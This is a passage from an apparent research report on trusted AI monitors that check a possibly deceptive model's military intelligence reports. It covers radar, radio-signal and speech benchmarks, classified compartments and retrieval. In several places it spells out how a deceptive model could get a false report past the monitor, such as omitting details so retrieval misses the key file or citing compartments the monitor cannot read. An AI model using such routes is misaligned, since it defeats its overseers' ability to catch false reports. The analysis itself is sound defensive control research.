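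The general models' scores may understate their ability to read radar, since two earlier models trained on radar also scored only about 1.5%. The test images and captions came from the same collections as the new model's training data, so that model had probably learned the style of the captions as well as how to read radar.

A second test supports this suspicion. The models had to identify ten kinds of military vehicle in radar images, and an answer counted as correct if the right vehicle was among the model's first five choices, so guessing would score 50%. The web-trained model scored 49%, a model trained on overhead photographs 60.1%, and the radar-trained model 60.5%. Radar training helped more on a set with 25 kinds of target, where guessing would score 20%. The web-trained model scored 20% on that set and the radar-trained model 41%.

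The general models did much better after a little training. Ma and colleagues kept each model unchanged and trained only a final layer on labelled radar images of the ten vehicles. The web-trained model then identified the right vehicle 80% of the time, compared with 87% for the radar-trained one. Apparently the general model could already detect many of the relevant patterns and mainly lacked the right labels for them. This suggests the domain gap is easier to close than the caption test implies.

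Radar training can also make a model worse at classifying overhead photographs. The paper's model started from one trained on such photographs, but after radar training it classified only 9% of overhead photographs correctly across 45 categories. A unit that uses both kinds of image might need two monitors.

Models that answer questions can also improve with radar training. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), a 7B Qwen model beat three radar experts and three lay people after training on radar images. The comparison used only 30 questions, so a single answer changed a score by more than 3 percentage points. The questions also came from the same dataset as the model's training data.

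The tests are so many, small and incompatible that it is hard to tell which kind of training works best. Chen and colleagues, all at NUDT, tried to answer this by rating 116 models, 40 of them vision-language models. They pooled published results and did not rerun the models, partly because some aren't publicly available. For most criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol read the papers and suggested ratings from 1 to 5, and human reviewers made the final decisions.

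The paper reports no clear advantage in radar tasks for vision-language models trained only on radar. The ratings in its table average 3.75 for the eight radar-only models, 3.7 for the ten also trained on other overhead images, and 2.7 for the 22 with no radar in their training. The paper attributes the lack of a clear advantage to radar-only models being smaller and having less data, because radar images are often restricted and labelling them takes an expert. Among models that process images without language, however, the radar-only ones rated highest.

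These ratings are a weak measure of accuracy. Only 30% of the task performance rating depends on how well a model handles radar zero-shot. The other 70% depends on how many tasks a paper covers, how rigorous its comparisons are and whether others can reproduce them, so two groups could get the same rating because their papers are equally thorough. The low rating for models without radar training is at least consistent with what Ma and colleagues measured.

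Even real test scores may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Chen and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote much better radar captions than LLaVA-1.5-7B on SARLANG-1M, but did worse than LLaVA on several measures in SAREval, another radar benchmark. Operators who chose a monitor based on one benchmark could easily choose the wrong monitor.

### Which false airfield reports a monitor could notice

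If the unit's monitor is about as good as the 4B Qwen model and receives ordinary satellite photographs of the airfield from both days, it is most likely to identify an obvious change, such as four bombers on an apron that was empty the day before. The Qwen model scored 91% at identifying changes.

We can convert that score into a rough catch rate if we assume that each question offers four answers, that the model picks the one it scores highest, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow the two bell curves from the previous section. A result of 91% then corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 and a catch rate of just under 60% at 1% false alarms. For the 2B model, which scored 57%, the catch rate would be about 10%. Both catch rates are probably too high, because a multiple-choice question suggests what to look for, unlike a report of "no change".

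The monitor should also be good at catching fabrications. A model that rejects 99% of claims about absent objects would probably flag a report that described a nonexistent radar station.

The same model was right only 52% of the time when it had to decide whether an object was present, which is no better than guessing if these are yes-or-no questions. The model may tend to answer "no", which could explain both results. This tendency would be dangerous in a monitor, because the monitor would agree that there were no bombers. GPT-5.4 was more balanced, scoring 89% on absent objects and 86% on presence.

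If 12 aircraft were already on the apron and the report left out the four new ones, the monitor would have to count the aircraft to notice, and it gets fewer than half of its counts right. A specialist aircraft detector could help. The monitor would be even less likely to notice if a report described a launch site as a supply depot, since it scored 26% on identifying the purpose of facilities, which is close to guessing. A model could also present an old photograph as last night's. The monitor scored only 39% on judging the season and similar clues, but ordinary software can check the file's date.

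The original story, however, uses radar images. The three main sets of radar questions that Chen and colleagues compare, including SARLANG-1M, don't test change detection, the skill that matters most for checking a report of "no change". Until someone tests that skill on radar images, the unit should assume that a general-purpose monitor can't check the report against the image. An analyst would then learn of the four bombers only if the monitored model's notes revealed them, or by luck.

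## Intercepted signals

The airfield unit has a second source that could reveal the four bombers, its recordings of the control tower's radio traffic. A controller may have cleared four aircraft to land. But the monitor usually gets only a few lines of text after many processing steps, and an error at any step can remove the evidence of the bombers.

### From antenna to report

1. A receiver measures the radio wave millions of times a second and stores each measurement as two numbers, the in-phase and quadrature values, or I/Q for short.
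2. Software turns these samples into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and signal strength as colour.
3. A detector marks the parts that stand out from the background noise.
4. A classifier labels each detected signal. The label may name the modulation, which is the way a transmitter varies its wave to carry information, or the emitter, such as a type of radar.
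5. A decoder uses the label to recover speech, text or data. If the unit can't break the encryption, the chain ends here, and analysts have only facts such as the time, frequency and length of the transmission.
6. A speech-recognition model transcribes the speech.
7. A translation model turns the transcript into English.
8. The monitored model summarizes the result for analysts.

The burst from the air-defence radar goes no further than the fourth step, because its pulses carry no message.

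| Stage | What a text-only monitor can read | What a vision-language monitor can add | What the monitor takes on faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Nothing useful | A plot of a short stretch | That the receiver was on the right frequency |
| Spectrogram | Nothing | The picture | Any detail the picture leaves out |
| Detection | The list of signals | A check for visible signals missing from the list | That no fainter signal was there |
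| Recognition | The label | A check of the label against the signal's shape | Distinctions the picture doesn't show |
| Decoding | Decoded text and data | Nothing | That the decoder used the right settings |
| Transcription | The transcript | Nothing | That the transcript matches the audio |
| Translation | Both texts, if it knows the language | Nothing | The translation, if it doesn't |
| Summary | The summary and the translation | Nothing | Every earlier stage |

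A model that accepts audio could check the transcript against the recording, but a text-only monitor depends entirely on the software that turns the signal into text. Zhai, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instruction-Conditioned Electromagnetic Spectrum Understanding via Budget-Adaptive Signal Tokenization* that a language model working from a detector's output can answer only in terms of the detector's labels. If the classifier mistakes the air-defence radar for a weather radar, the monitor will compare the report with the words "weather radar" and find no contradiction.

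### What the picture leaves out

The receiver produces the I/Q values by comparing the incoming wave with two copies of a reference tone, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The wave's strength is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle of the point (I, Q). If I is 3 and Q is 4, the strength is 5 and the phase is about 53°. Many transmitters encode data in phase jumps. One common scheme uses four phases, so each jump carries two bits.

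A receiver that takes 20 million samples a second, each made up of two numbers, produces 40 million numbers a second. Even at one token per number, a language model with room for a million tokens could take in only 25 milliseconds of signal. In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) call it computationally infeasible to feed raw samples directly into a language model, and use spectrograms instead.

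To make a spectrogram, software cuts the samples into short blocks and measures the strength of each frequency within each block. With 512 samples per block at the same rate, a block lasts 25.6 microseconds and each frequency band is about 39 kilohertz wide. Shorter blocks would give finer timing but wider bands, because the block's length multiplied by the band's width always equals 1. A one-microsecond radar pulse fills only 4% of a 25.6-microsecond block, so the spectrogram can't show how long the pulse was.

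The usual spectrogram also discards phase. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Seeing Radio* by training a 7B Qwen model on both spectrograms and plots of the I/Q values. With noise-free signals, the model identified phase-based modulations 33% of the time from the spectrogram and 95% of the time from the plot. For the kind of modulation used in Wi-Fi and 5G, which spreads data over many narrow frequencies, it scored 89% from the spectrogram and 43% from the plot. Given both pictures, it scored about 90% on both kinds. A monitor that gets only the spectrogram would therefore miss many false labels that it could have caught with the I/Q plot.

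### Faint signals

A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which engineers measure in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and at −20 dB the noise is 100 times stronger. In open space, doubling the distance to a transmitter weakens the signal by 6 dB. An aircraft that listens from 200 km instead of 50 km loses 12 dB, so a clear signal at 10 dB would drop to −2 dB.

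The best-known public test of modulation recognition is RadioML, whose first versions date from 2016. According to *HFEMCNet* (2026), RadioML's creators simulated the signals, using Shakespeare's text for the digital modulations and recorded audio for the analogue ones, and then added noise, echoes and fading. One version, RadioML2016.10a, has 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB.

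RadioML is old, but researchers still use it to compare new classifiers. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) compares six. The best averaged 64% accuracy on that version across all noise levels and reached 93.5% at the noise level where it did best. On a larger version with 24 modulations, it averaged 64% and peaked at 97%. Below −10 dB, all six did about equally badly because noise hid the differences between modulations. *MCANet* (2025) reports that its classifier was close to random guessing at −20 dB on a related dataset.

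A tool advertised as 94% accurate could therefore be nearly useless on a distant transmitter. A stronger monitor wouldn't help much either, because it can't recover information that the noise has destroyed. Noise can even make the capability gap look smaller, because both models end up guessing.

Noise also makes deliberate errors harder to identify. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −15 dB, an honest model would often get the label wrong, so a wrong label is almost no evidence of deceit. The unit should at least give the monitor the SNR along with each label, and send important reports based on faint signals to an analyst regardless of their suspicion scores.

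Training can help somewhat in the middle of the range. In *MERLIN*, Shen, She and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of a standard signal-reading language model collapsed below 0 dB, and that adding noisy examples to its training barely helped. A second round of training, which taught the model to represent a noisy signal the same way as a clean one, worked better.

Strong signals can be ambiguous too. In RadioML, some kinds of analogue voice transmission are hard to tell apart because the signal becomes a plain, unvarying wave whenever the speaker pauses. Control towers mostly use analogue voice radio, and their traffic is full of pauses.

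### Language models on radio data

Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether general vision-language models can read pictures of radio signals and how much training helps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | General models, zero-shot | After radio training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation, ten choices, no noise (*Seeing Radio*) | 10 | 10–18 | 77–91 |
| Wireless standard and direction of transmission (*RF-GPT*) | 5 | 5 | over 99 |
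| Details of a 5G signal (*RF-GPT*) | 24 | about 20 | 72–77 |

General models did no better than guessing on most of these tasks. A few examples helped a little. In *Seeing Radio*, two labelled pictures for each possible answer raised the best score to 36%.

*PReD* (Han, Xiao et al., 2026) tested larger models on noisy signals. Seven general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12% and 29% on identifying modulation. Each question had five options, one of which was "unable to answer", so guessing would score 20–25%. A specially trained 8B model scored 72%. That score isn't directly comparable with the RadioML classifiers' 64% average, because those classifiers had to choose among 11 modulations.

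Size did not make up for the lack of training. The 8B version of Qwen3-VL scored 12% and the 235B version 20%. The 8B model may have chosen "unable to answer" more often, which counts as wrong on the test. That would be useful in a monitor, since operators could send those cases to a human.

Han and colleagues also asked for the width, spacing and number of pulses, which analysts use to identify a radar. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56% right when it could choose from a list, but only 12% when it had to give the value without one. The trained model scored 97% and 82% respectively. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate a general model's ability. A monitor checking a report has a task between these two, because the report contains one value but no alternatives to compare it with.

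If the monitored model and the monitor are both general models, neither can read the signals, and the capability gap between them is close to zero. The gap becomes large if the unit trains only the monitored model on radio data. On Han and colleagues' modulation test, the trained model beat the untrained 8B Qwen model by 60 points. Training the monitor as well would close that gap, but a monitor that scores 72% on multiple-choice questions would still catch only about a quarter of false modulation labels at a 1% false alarm rate. This estimate uses the same rough conversion as for the imagery tests.

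Some of the trained models' scores are also less impressive than they look. On the hardest version of a test with several signals in one picture, the larger RF-GPT model has a published score of 48%, but only 9% of its answers are fully correct according to the paper's error analysis. The model scored over 99% on wireless standards, but the test signals were simulated with the same software as its training data.

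In a follow-up study, *RF-Analyzer*, Bara, Bariah and colleagues (2026) tested that model and two other vision-language models on real transmissions. They connected the models to a receiver in Abu Dhabi and recorded six scenes three times each. The models received the spectrogram, the centre frequency and the sampling rate. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no radio training, wrongly reported 13 times that no signal was present, even where one was clearly visible. It mistook the bright colours of a strong signal for an empty background. Llama 3.2 Vision made the same error 8 times, and RF-GPT twice.

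This would be as dangerous in a monitor as a tendency to answer "no" to questions about satellite images. Llama also appears to have copied the sampling rate from the prompt in 70% of its estimates of a signal's bandwidth. A monitor that treats text in its prompt as evidence in this way might also copy the monitored model's account of a signal.

RF-GPT was much better at describing a signal's shape than at identifying the signal. It labelled an FM radio broadcast as DVB-S2, a satellite television standard, and still received full marks, because the scoring only required the right family of technology and both are broadcasts. It also received full marks on a scene of short pulses, although its sample answer describes a continuous signal. The test was small, and three of its five researchers also worked on RF-GPT, so an independent test would provide stronger evidence. But the results suggest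 that a trained monitor could notice that a signal was missing from a report well before operators could trust it to correct a label.

In the version with a faint transmitter (a Bluetooth mouse in a shielded bag), neither general model reported any signal. RF-GPT reported two overlapping signals.

Giving the model the raw samples along with the picture helps, if a separate component first compresses the samples to a manageable length. Zhai and colleagues did this with two small models, and accuracy at identifying modulation rose from 34% to 41% for one and from 26% to 44% for the other. Some of the gain may come from differences in training. A specialist classifier reached only 49% on the same kind of data, so the task was hard even for software built for it.

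All the general models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, though a trusted monitor would probably be smaller and older.

### Speech, transcripts and translation

Once the chain produces text, even a small monitor can be useful. For example, it could detect that the translation includes "flight of four, cleared to land" while the report reads "no change". This works only if transcription and translation preserve what was said.

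The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) reports an error rate of 1.19% on ATCOSim for a version of OpenAI's Whisper model fine-tuned on air-traffic speech. But ATCOSim consists of clean recordings from control-room simulations, without the static and interference of a real radio link.

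Speech recognition can be far less accurate on real recordings. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a system built on Whisper transcribed speech from a body-worn camera with a word error rate of 32%. The figure comes from a single 484-word transcript, so it is only an example. Of the 157 errors, 84 were wrong words, 46 were missing words and 27 were added words. Cleaning up the audio first made the transcript worse, probably because it removed sounds that the recognizer needed. Filtering static out of intercepts could cause the same problem.

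Missing words are the most dangerous kind of transcription error for a monitor, because a transcript with a gap can still read well. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) describes a Whisper set-up whose error rate rose from 1% on normal speech to 43% on whispered speech. Nearly all of the increase was missing words, because a separate speech-detection program had discarded the whispers before Whisper received them. The error rates of several other systems changed by less than one percentage point on the same kind of speech, so the whispers were clear enough to transcribe.

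The same could happen to a faint voice from the tower. In a transcript of 200 words, losing "flight of four" adds only 1.5 percentage points to the error rate, but it removes the mention of the bombers. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will receive the words that matter.

A vision-language monitor can't easily get around this by looking at a spectrogram of the speech. In *Seeing isn't Hearing* (2025), open-weight models had to match spectrograms to the right answer out of four, and all of them scored around 25%, no better than guessing. Training helped some of the smaller models, but the task remained difficult. Running a second speech-recognition system on the original audio is more promising because the monitor could compare the two transcripts as text. The second system would need its own speech detector, or both transcripts might have the same gap.

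Translation can also hide errors. A monitor that can process the original language can compare the transcript with the English version, but a small model may do this poorly for a language or dialect with little text or audio to train on. It then has to rely on the translation. Translation models often produce fluent English from a garbled transcript, so a mistake that was obvious in the original may be hard to spot in the English.

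Errors also accumulate across detection, transcription and translation. Suppose, hypothetically, that the detector picks up 95% of important transmissions, the transcript keeps the crucial phrase in 85% of those, and the translation preserves it in 90% of the transcripts that contain it. The monitor would then receive the phrase in only about 73% of cases. Even a monitor that caught every contradiction in the text would miss more than a quarter of the cases, and no one could tell which ones from its scores or the text.

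### Civilian data and real intercepts

There is very little public evidence about real signals intelligence, partly because of secrecy. Shen and colleagues say public data that pairs signals with text is extremely scarce because the signals are confidential and complex. Only 588,000 of the roughly 36 million signals in their own collection (1.6%) are real recordings. The RF-GPT researchers knew of no large set of real radio signals with expert descriptions, and trained their model entirely on simulations. General surveys don't fill this gap. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about uses in intelligence analysis, and signals intelligence came up only in what the paper calls "a well-known generic list" of sources.

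A high score on civilian signals does not show that a model can recognize military ones. Wi-Fi and 5G follow published standards, whereas a military radar may change its frequency and pulse pattern to avoid recognition. A civilian classifier has also normally learned the correct label for the signals it is tested on, but an intercepted signal may come from a transmitter that nobody has recorded before. In *Seeing Radio*, accuracy fell as the researchers left more modulations out of the training data. Han and colleagues' model scored 66% on a RadioML set it had not trained on, which is encouraging, but that set is closely related to its training data. Identifying a particular military emitter also depends on reference libraries that are mostly classified.

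The speech results have similar limits. Controllers and police officers mostly want their listeners to understand them, but military speakers may use code words, switch languages or keep transmissions as short as possible. A monitor couldn't infer from a perfect transcript of "the guests have arrived" that four bombers had landed. The speech tests above also didn't measure translation, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors it would add.

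These civilian tests also don't include an enemy who wants the unit to intercept false signals. The airfield's operators could broadcast recorded tower traffic from an ordinary night while the bombers land in radio silence. The monitored model's honest report of routine traffic would match the transcript when the monitor compared them.

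## Military language and classified context

Even with an accurate English version of the tower's radio traffic, the monitor can misjudge the report if it can't interpret the terms or lacks other information that the unit has. It may be unfamiliar with abbreviations, report formats, rules of engagement and doctrine (the armed forces' written guidance on how to operate). Much of this is in manuals that anyone can download, so a better monitor, or one with better instructions, could handle it. Other information exists only in files that the monitor isn't allowed to read, so making the monitor more capable wouldn't give it that information.

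### Abbreviations and report formats

If the monitored model writes "EW active, north end", EW could stand for early warning or electronic warfare. An early-warning radar at an airfield is routine, but electronic warfare could mean someone is jamming sensors to hide an arrival. A monitor that assumes the routine meaning will give the report a low score.

Programs that resolve ambiguous abbreviations mostly learn from examples labelled by hand. *Unsupervised Abbreviation Disambiguation* (Ciosici, Sommer and Assent, 2019) explains that these examples are expensive to produce and that the resulting programs are of limited use on other text. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) points out that military text poses problems of doctrine and procedure as well as vocabulary.

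Report formats can mislead a monitor too. A military message might give the time of an image as "062130Z OCT 26", which means 21:30 on 6 October 2026 in Coordinated Universal Time. At an airfield three hours ahead, that is 00:30 on 7 October. Suppose the tower cleared four bombers to land at 23:00 local time on 6 October. A monitor that took 21:30 for local time would conclude that the image came before the landing, and would accept the report's failure to mention the bombers. A glossary and a line of code to convert times would prevent both mistakes.

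### Two tests of military rules

Two benchmarks published in 2026 cover the legal rules for using force, which earlier public tests of military AI mostly left out. A report that proposes the airfield's control tower as a target raises a legal question that a "no change" report rarely does, and a monitor might have to notice that the tower stands next to a hospital.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the US military's legal and ethical rules. The researchers, who work at Virginia Tech and had US Navy funding, took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, its ethics regulation and a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the clauses into multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. The test has 519 questions with three options each, so random guessing would score about 33%.

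The researchers tested 21 models zero-shot and published average scores for 20 of them. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%. Among the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.9%, Llama 3 8B 88.7% and Mistral 7B 81.1%. Larger models didn't always score higher, as an 80B Qwen model scored only 82.4%.

These gaps are larger when converted to catch rates using the rough method from the imagery tests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 95.4% corresponds to a catch rate of about two thirds, 90.9% to about half and 81.1% to about a quarter. Even these estimates are probably too high. In one sample question, on civilian casualties, both wrong options are absolute ("regardless", "without restriction") and the right one is long and carefully qualified, so a model could pick it without knowing any doctrine.

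Johns and colleagues suggest using the questions to train small models that flag rule violations in larger models' output. These small models would be close to trusted monitors, but they would detect unlawful advice rather than deception.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had military law experts annotate each one. Nine models acted as the commander and wrote a plan. Three large models then graded the plans against checklists the experts had written. The table gives results for five of the nine as percentages. The first column is the share of decisions that stayed within the law where a legal limit applied, and the second is the share of those limits the model mentioned.

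| Model | Lawful decisions | Limits mentioned | Lawful decisions after 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 90.4 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 | 70.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 30.2 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 28.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 25.4 | 7.5 |

Llama 3.2 3B broke the law 69% of the time. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, which suggests that they failed to recognize the limit rather than knowingly ignoring it.

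The last column shows the effect of storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to fit a model onto a laptop. This cut lawful decisions by more than 60% in all three small models, while the quality of their tactics fell by 21–45%. If a unit tested a monitor at full precision and then compressed it to save money, the monitor could perform much worse than it did in testing.

The results probably exaggerate how poorly a trusted monitor would do. The small models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and a monitor could be several times larger. They also scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for tactics, so some may have been unable to write a usable plan of any kind. Three of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges, so each helped grade its own work. The checklists limit how much this could distort the scores.

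The most useful part of the paper for monitoring is a small experiment in its appendix. Five large models judged whether 27 plans were lawful, first with the experts' checklist and then without it. Judging by the published percentages, 14 of the plans seem to have been unlawful. With the checklist, the models caught 84% of the unlawful plans on average and wrongly flagged 6% of the lawful ones. Without it, they caught 63% and wrongly flagged 20%. If the operators allowed only 1% false alarms, the formula would give a catch rate of about 59% with the checklist and 12% without it.

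The sample is tiny, and none of the small models served as a judge. But the models that did judge performed far better when someone had written down what to look for, so expert checklists are an easy thing to try before retraining a monitor.

Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Ruiz and Sell's *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes a set of tests of US Army knowledge whose rankings the Army doesn't plan to publish, because they could show adversaries which models score highest.

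### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The rules of engagement in ARMOR 2025 come from a classroom text. The rules for a current operation may be classified, in which case a model could score 100% on the test without having learned them.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification by the harm that disclosure could do to US national security. Information is confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. According to the IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person needs a clearance for the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information to read a file.

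A compartment further restricts access to information about a particular source, method or operation. Only people on its access list may read that information, so two analysts with top-secret clearances may be barred from each other's files. In German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no reason to read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. The same restriction can apply to models, so a company's agreement to run its model on a classified network doesn't by itself give the model access to every file there.

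Three kinds of secret are especially important to a monitor:

- **Source identities.** A warning of a missile launch deserves more belief if it comes from an officer in the launch crew than from a cook who overheard a rumour.
- **Sensor limits.** "No radar emissions detected" means little if the receiver was out of range for half the night.
- **Current operations.** A burst from the air-defence radar is less alarming if the unit's own side had just flown a drone past it.

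Except for leaks, public training data doesn't contain these facts, and no public benchmark measures whether a model can use them. A government could build a secret benchmark. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities, but judging intelligence reports is a different skill. Even a model trained on secret files would lack information newer than those files, such as reports from last night's drone flight.

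### A launch warning that the monitor can't check

Return to the night when no bombers arrived and the image showed only two fuel trucks beside the north shelter. Suppose the unit also has an agent at the airfield, whose messages are in a compartment. The monitored model may read them and the monitor may not. The monitor receives the image, the transcript of routine tower traffic and the report. There are four possibilities, with invented scores:

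| Agent's message | Report | Is the report true? | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew preparing to launch | "Launch likely by morning" | Yes | 80 |
| No sign of a launch | "Launch likely by morning" | No | 80 |
| No sign of a launch | "No change" | Yes | 12 |
| Crew preparing to launch | "No change" | No | 12 |

The monitor's score depends only on what the report claims. The supporting evidence is in the compartment, which the monitor can't see, so the true warning looks unsupported and the monitor can't refute the false one. On these reports d′ is zero however capable the monitor is, because its input is identical in the true and false cases. With an unfamiliar radar image, by contrast, the evidence is in the input and a better model could find it.

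A secret event may leave traces elsewhere. For example, preparations for a launch might show up in a later image. Operators could also record how often the model's warnings come true, but that record builds up slowly, and one failed warning is weak evidence against the model because a real launch order can be cancelled.

The operators could tell the monitor to accept any claim that cites the compartment, but then a deceptive model could get any false report through by citing it. They could tell it to flag every such claim instead. If 40 of the day's 200 reports cited compartments, those 40 would more than fill the ten available reviews, leaving none for other reports. An analyst without access to the compartment couldn't determine whether those claims were true anyway.

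A monitor might not notice that information was missing. When Li and colleagues removed information from their scenarios, the models didn't usually become more cautious or ask for clarification. They relied on whatever was left, such as troop numbers. When Li and colleagues instead replaced 40% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactics dropped from 0.84 to 0.48, and models tended to follow one version and ignore the other. The models were planning operations, not checking reports, but a monitor that handled contradictions this way would miss the discrepancies it was meant to find.

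### The Iraq dossier of 2002

Compartmented intelligence has also kept human experts from checking claims. In September 2002, when the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff wanted careful caveats on its claims about chemical and biological weapons. One of them, Brian Jones, recalled in *There was a lack of substantive evidence* that officials told the experts that other intelligence resolved their reservations but was too sensitive for them to see. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) was to show it only to the staff's two most senior members.

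The Butler Review, an official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that this had led to a stronger assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified. According to passages quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, the decision also deprived MI6 of expertise that would have helped it judge a new source. The inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records that MI6 had withdrawn the report by the time of the review, which called it "unsafe".

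People who had access but not expertise didn't expose the error either. The Iraq Inquiry notes that a committee of parliamentarians saw the secret intelligence and wrote in September 2003 that it understood why senior officials had taken the view they did. A monitor with access to the agent's messages but little expertise in missile launches would be in the committee's position.

The review found no convincing evidence that the experts couldn't have had access. Some of today's barriers may be just as avoidable. An August 2026 notice about the US military's classification process described high error rates and frequent over-classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The AI classification tools the Pentagon is piloting might remove some of these barriers, but they might also misclassify information faster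 than people do.

### One monitor for everything or one per compartment

To close the access gap, operators could clear a single monitor for every compartment. The monitor could then check the launch warning against the agent's messages and detect whether an intercept in a second compartment contradicted them.

But all the unit's secrets would then pass through one system. If the monitor learned the secrets in training, the right prompts could extract them, which is why Raymond told German that with such a model "compartmentalization goes out the window". Operators can reduce this risk by giving the monitor the files only as input and erasing them after each report.

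The scores could still leak information. If "no change" normally scores 12 and tonight scores 80, an analyst without access can infer that the compartment contains something alarming. Under the 2009 order, a written explanation would have to carry the markings of the files it drew on, so the same analyst couldn't read it. The order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, and a monitor that reads everything would produce such combinations constantly. The unit would need reviewers with access to every compartment, and there may be very few, as in the Iraq case, where there were two.

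The alternative is one monitor per compartment, which limits the damage from a leak to that compartment. But a report that drew on five compartments would need five monitors to score it. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and they erred independently, together they would flag 4.9% of good reports. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports a day, that is about 490 false alarms a day, when reviewers can check only 100 reports. To bring the total back to 1%, the operators would have to hold each monitor to about 0.2%, and the catch rate of a monitor with a d′ of 3 would fall from 75% to 55%. Copies of one model would probably raise many of the same false alarms, so the combined false-alarm rate would rise less and the operators would give up less of the catch rate to correct it.

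Separate monitors would also miss contradictions between compartments. If the agent reports a launch and an intercept in another compartment shows that the crew has gone home, neither monitor has the information to detect the conflict. The unit could add a monitor for every combination of compartments, but 20 compartments have over a million combinations. *SecureLLM* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a model once per compartment and combining only the parts that a given user may access, so 20 compartments would take 20 rounds of training. The paper tested this on turning questions into database queries, which is a very different task from judging an agent's message.

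Training a separate model for each level of access also leaves each one with less data to learn from, which *DOMBA* (2024) found can make the models much less useful. *DOMBA* instead trains two models on different secrets and blends their outputs to suppress information that only one of them learned. This protects the secrets, but a monitor built this way could miss a false report if only one model learned the fact that exposes it.

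A reasonable compromise is for the operators to let the monitor read whatever the monitored model may read for each report, then erase the monitor's input afterwards. Withholding the agent's messages from the monitor protects very little, because the monitored model already has them and the operators trust it less. People with access to the relevant compartments would still have to review the flags and look for contradictions between files that no single report brings together.

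## Supplying the missing knowledge without retraining

Once the operators have decided what the monitor may read, they still have to give it the relevant parts for each report. They can look up documents, run specialist software on the raw data, make the monitored model show its evidence, or have two strong models debate the report. None of these methods changes the monitor's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

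### Looking up documents

Retrieval means finding relevant documents at the time of use and adding them to a model's input. It has four steps.

1. Software cuts the unit's glossaries, manuals and past reports into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a report arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages.
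3. It gives the monitor these passages along with the report and the evidence.
4. The monitor scores the report, and the software erases the session.

German describes similar secure systems for US government clients, in which each analyst's library holds only the files that analyst is cleared to see. A monitor's library would have the same compartment limits.

If a report contains "AOB unchanged", retrieval can give the monitor the glossary entry for AOB. If a squadron moves, the unit can add the new file, and the monitor will have it for the next report. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, judges caught far more unlawful plans when they had an expert checklist, which suggests that supplying the right text can help a great deal.

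The difficulty is getting the right text to the model. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three pilots rated several models' answers to questions about a manual on fighter tactics. On one question, about the weaknesses of a formation called Fighting Wing, every pilot gave every model 3 out of 5. The paper suggests the retrieved passages were the cause, because changing the model made no difference. The system retrieved five passages of 1,200 characters but had room for only 4,000 characters, so about three passages reached the model in full.

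A monitor that bases its search on the report can miss the file it needs. In the airfield case, the restricted file links fuel trucks at the north shelter to missile launches. A report of "no change" doesn't mention trucks, so a search based on its wording probably won't find the file. A deceptive model could leave the trucks out for that reason. It would be safer to search by site and retrieve recent files on the airfield regardless of what the report claims.

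Searching with the image itself would be better still, but that requires another model to connect images with text. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) lists this kind of search as future work. The paper treats its evaluation of the current system as only indicative because few analysts were available.

### Specialist detectors

A specialist detector is a program trained for one job, such as recognizing vehicles or identifying a signal's modulation. It takes the raw image or signal and returns a short list of what it detected, such as each aircraft with its position and a confidence score. Even a text-only monitor can compare that list with the report. A program that only counts aircraft is also unlikely to scheme, so using one adds little to what the operators have to trust.

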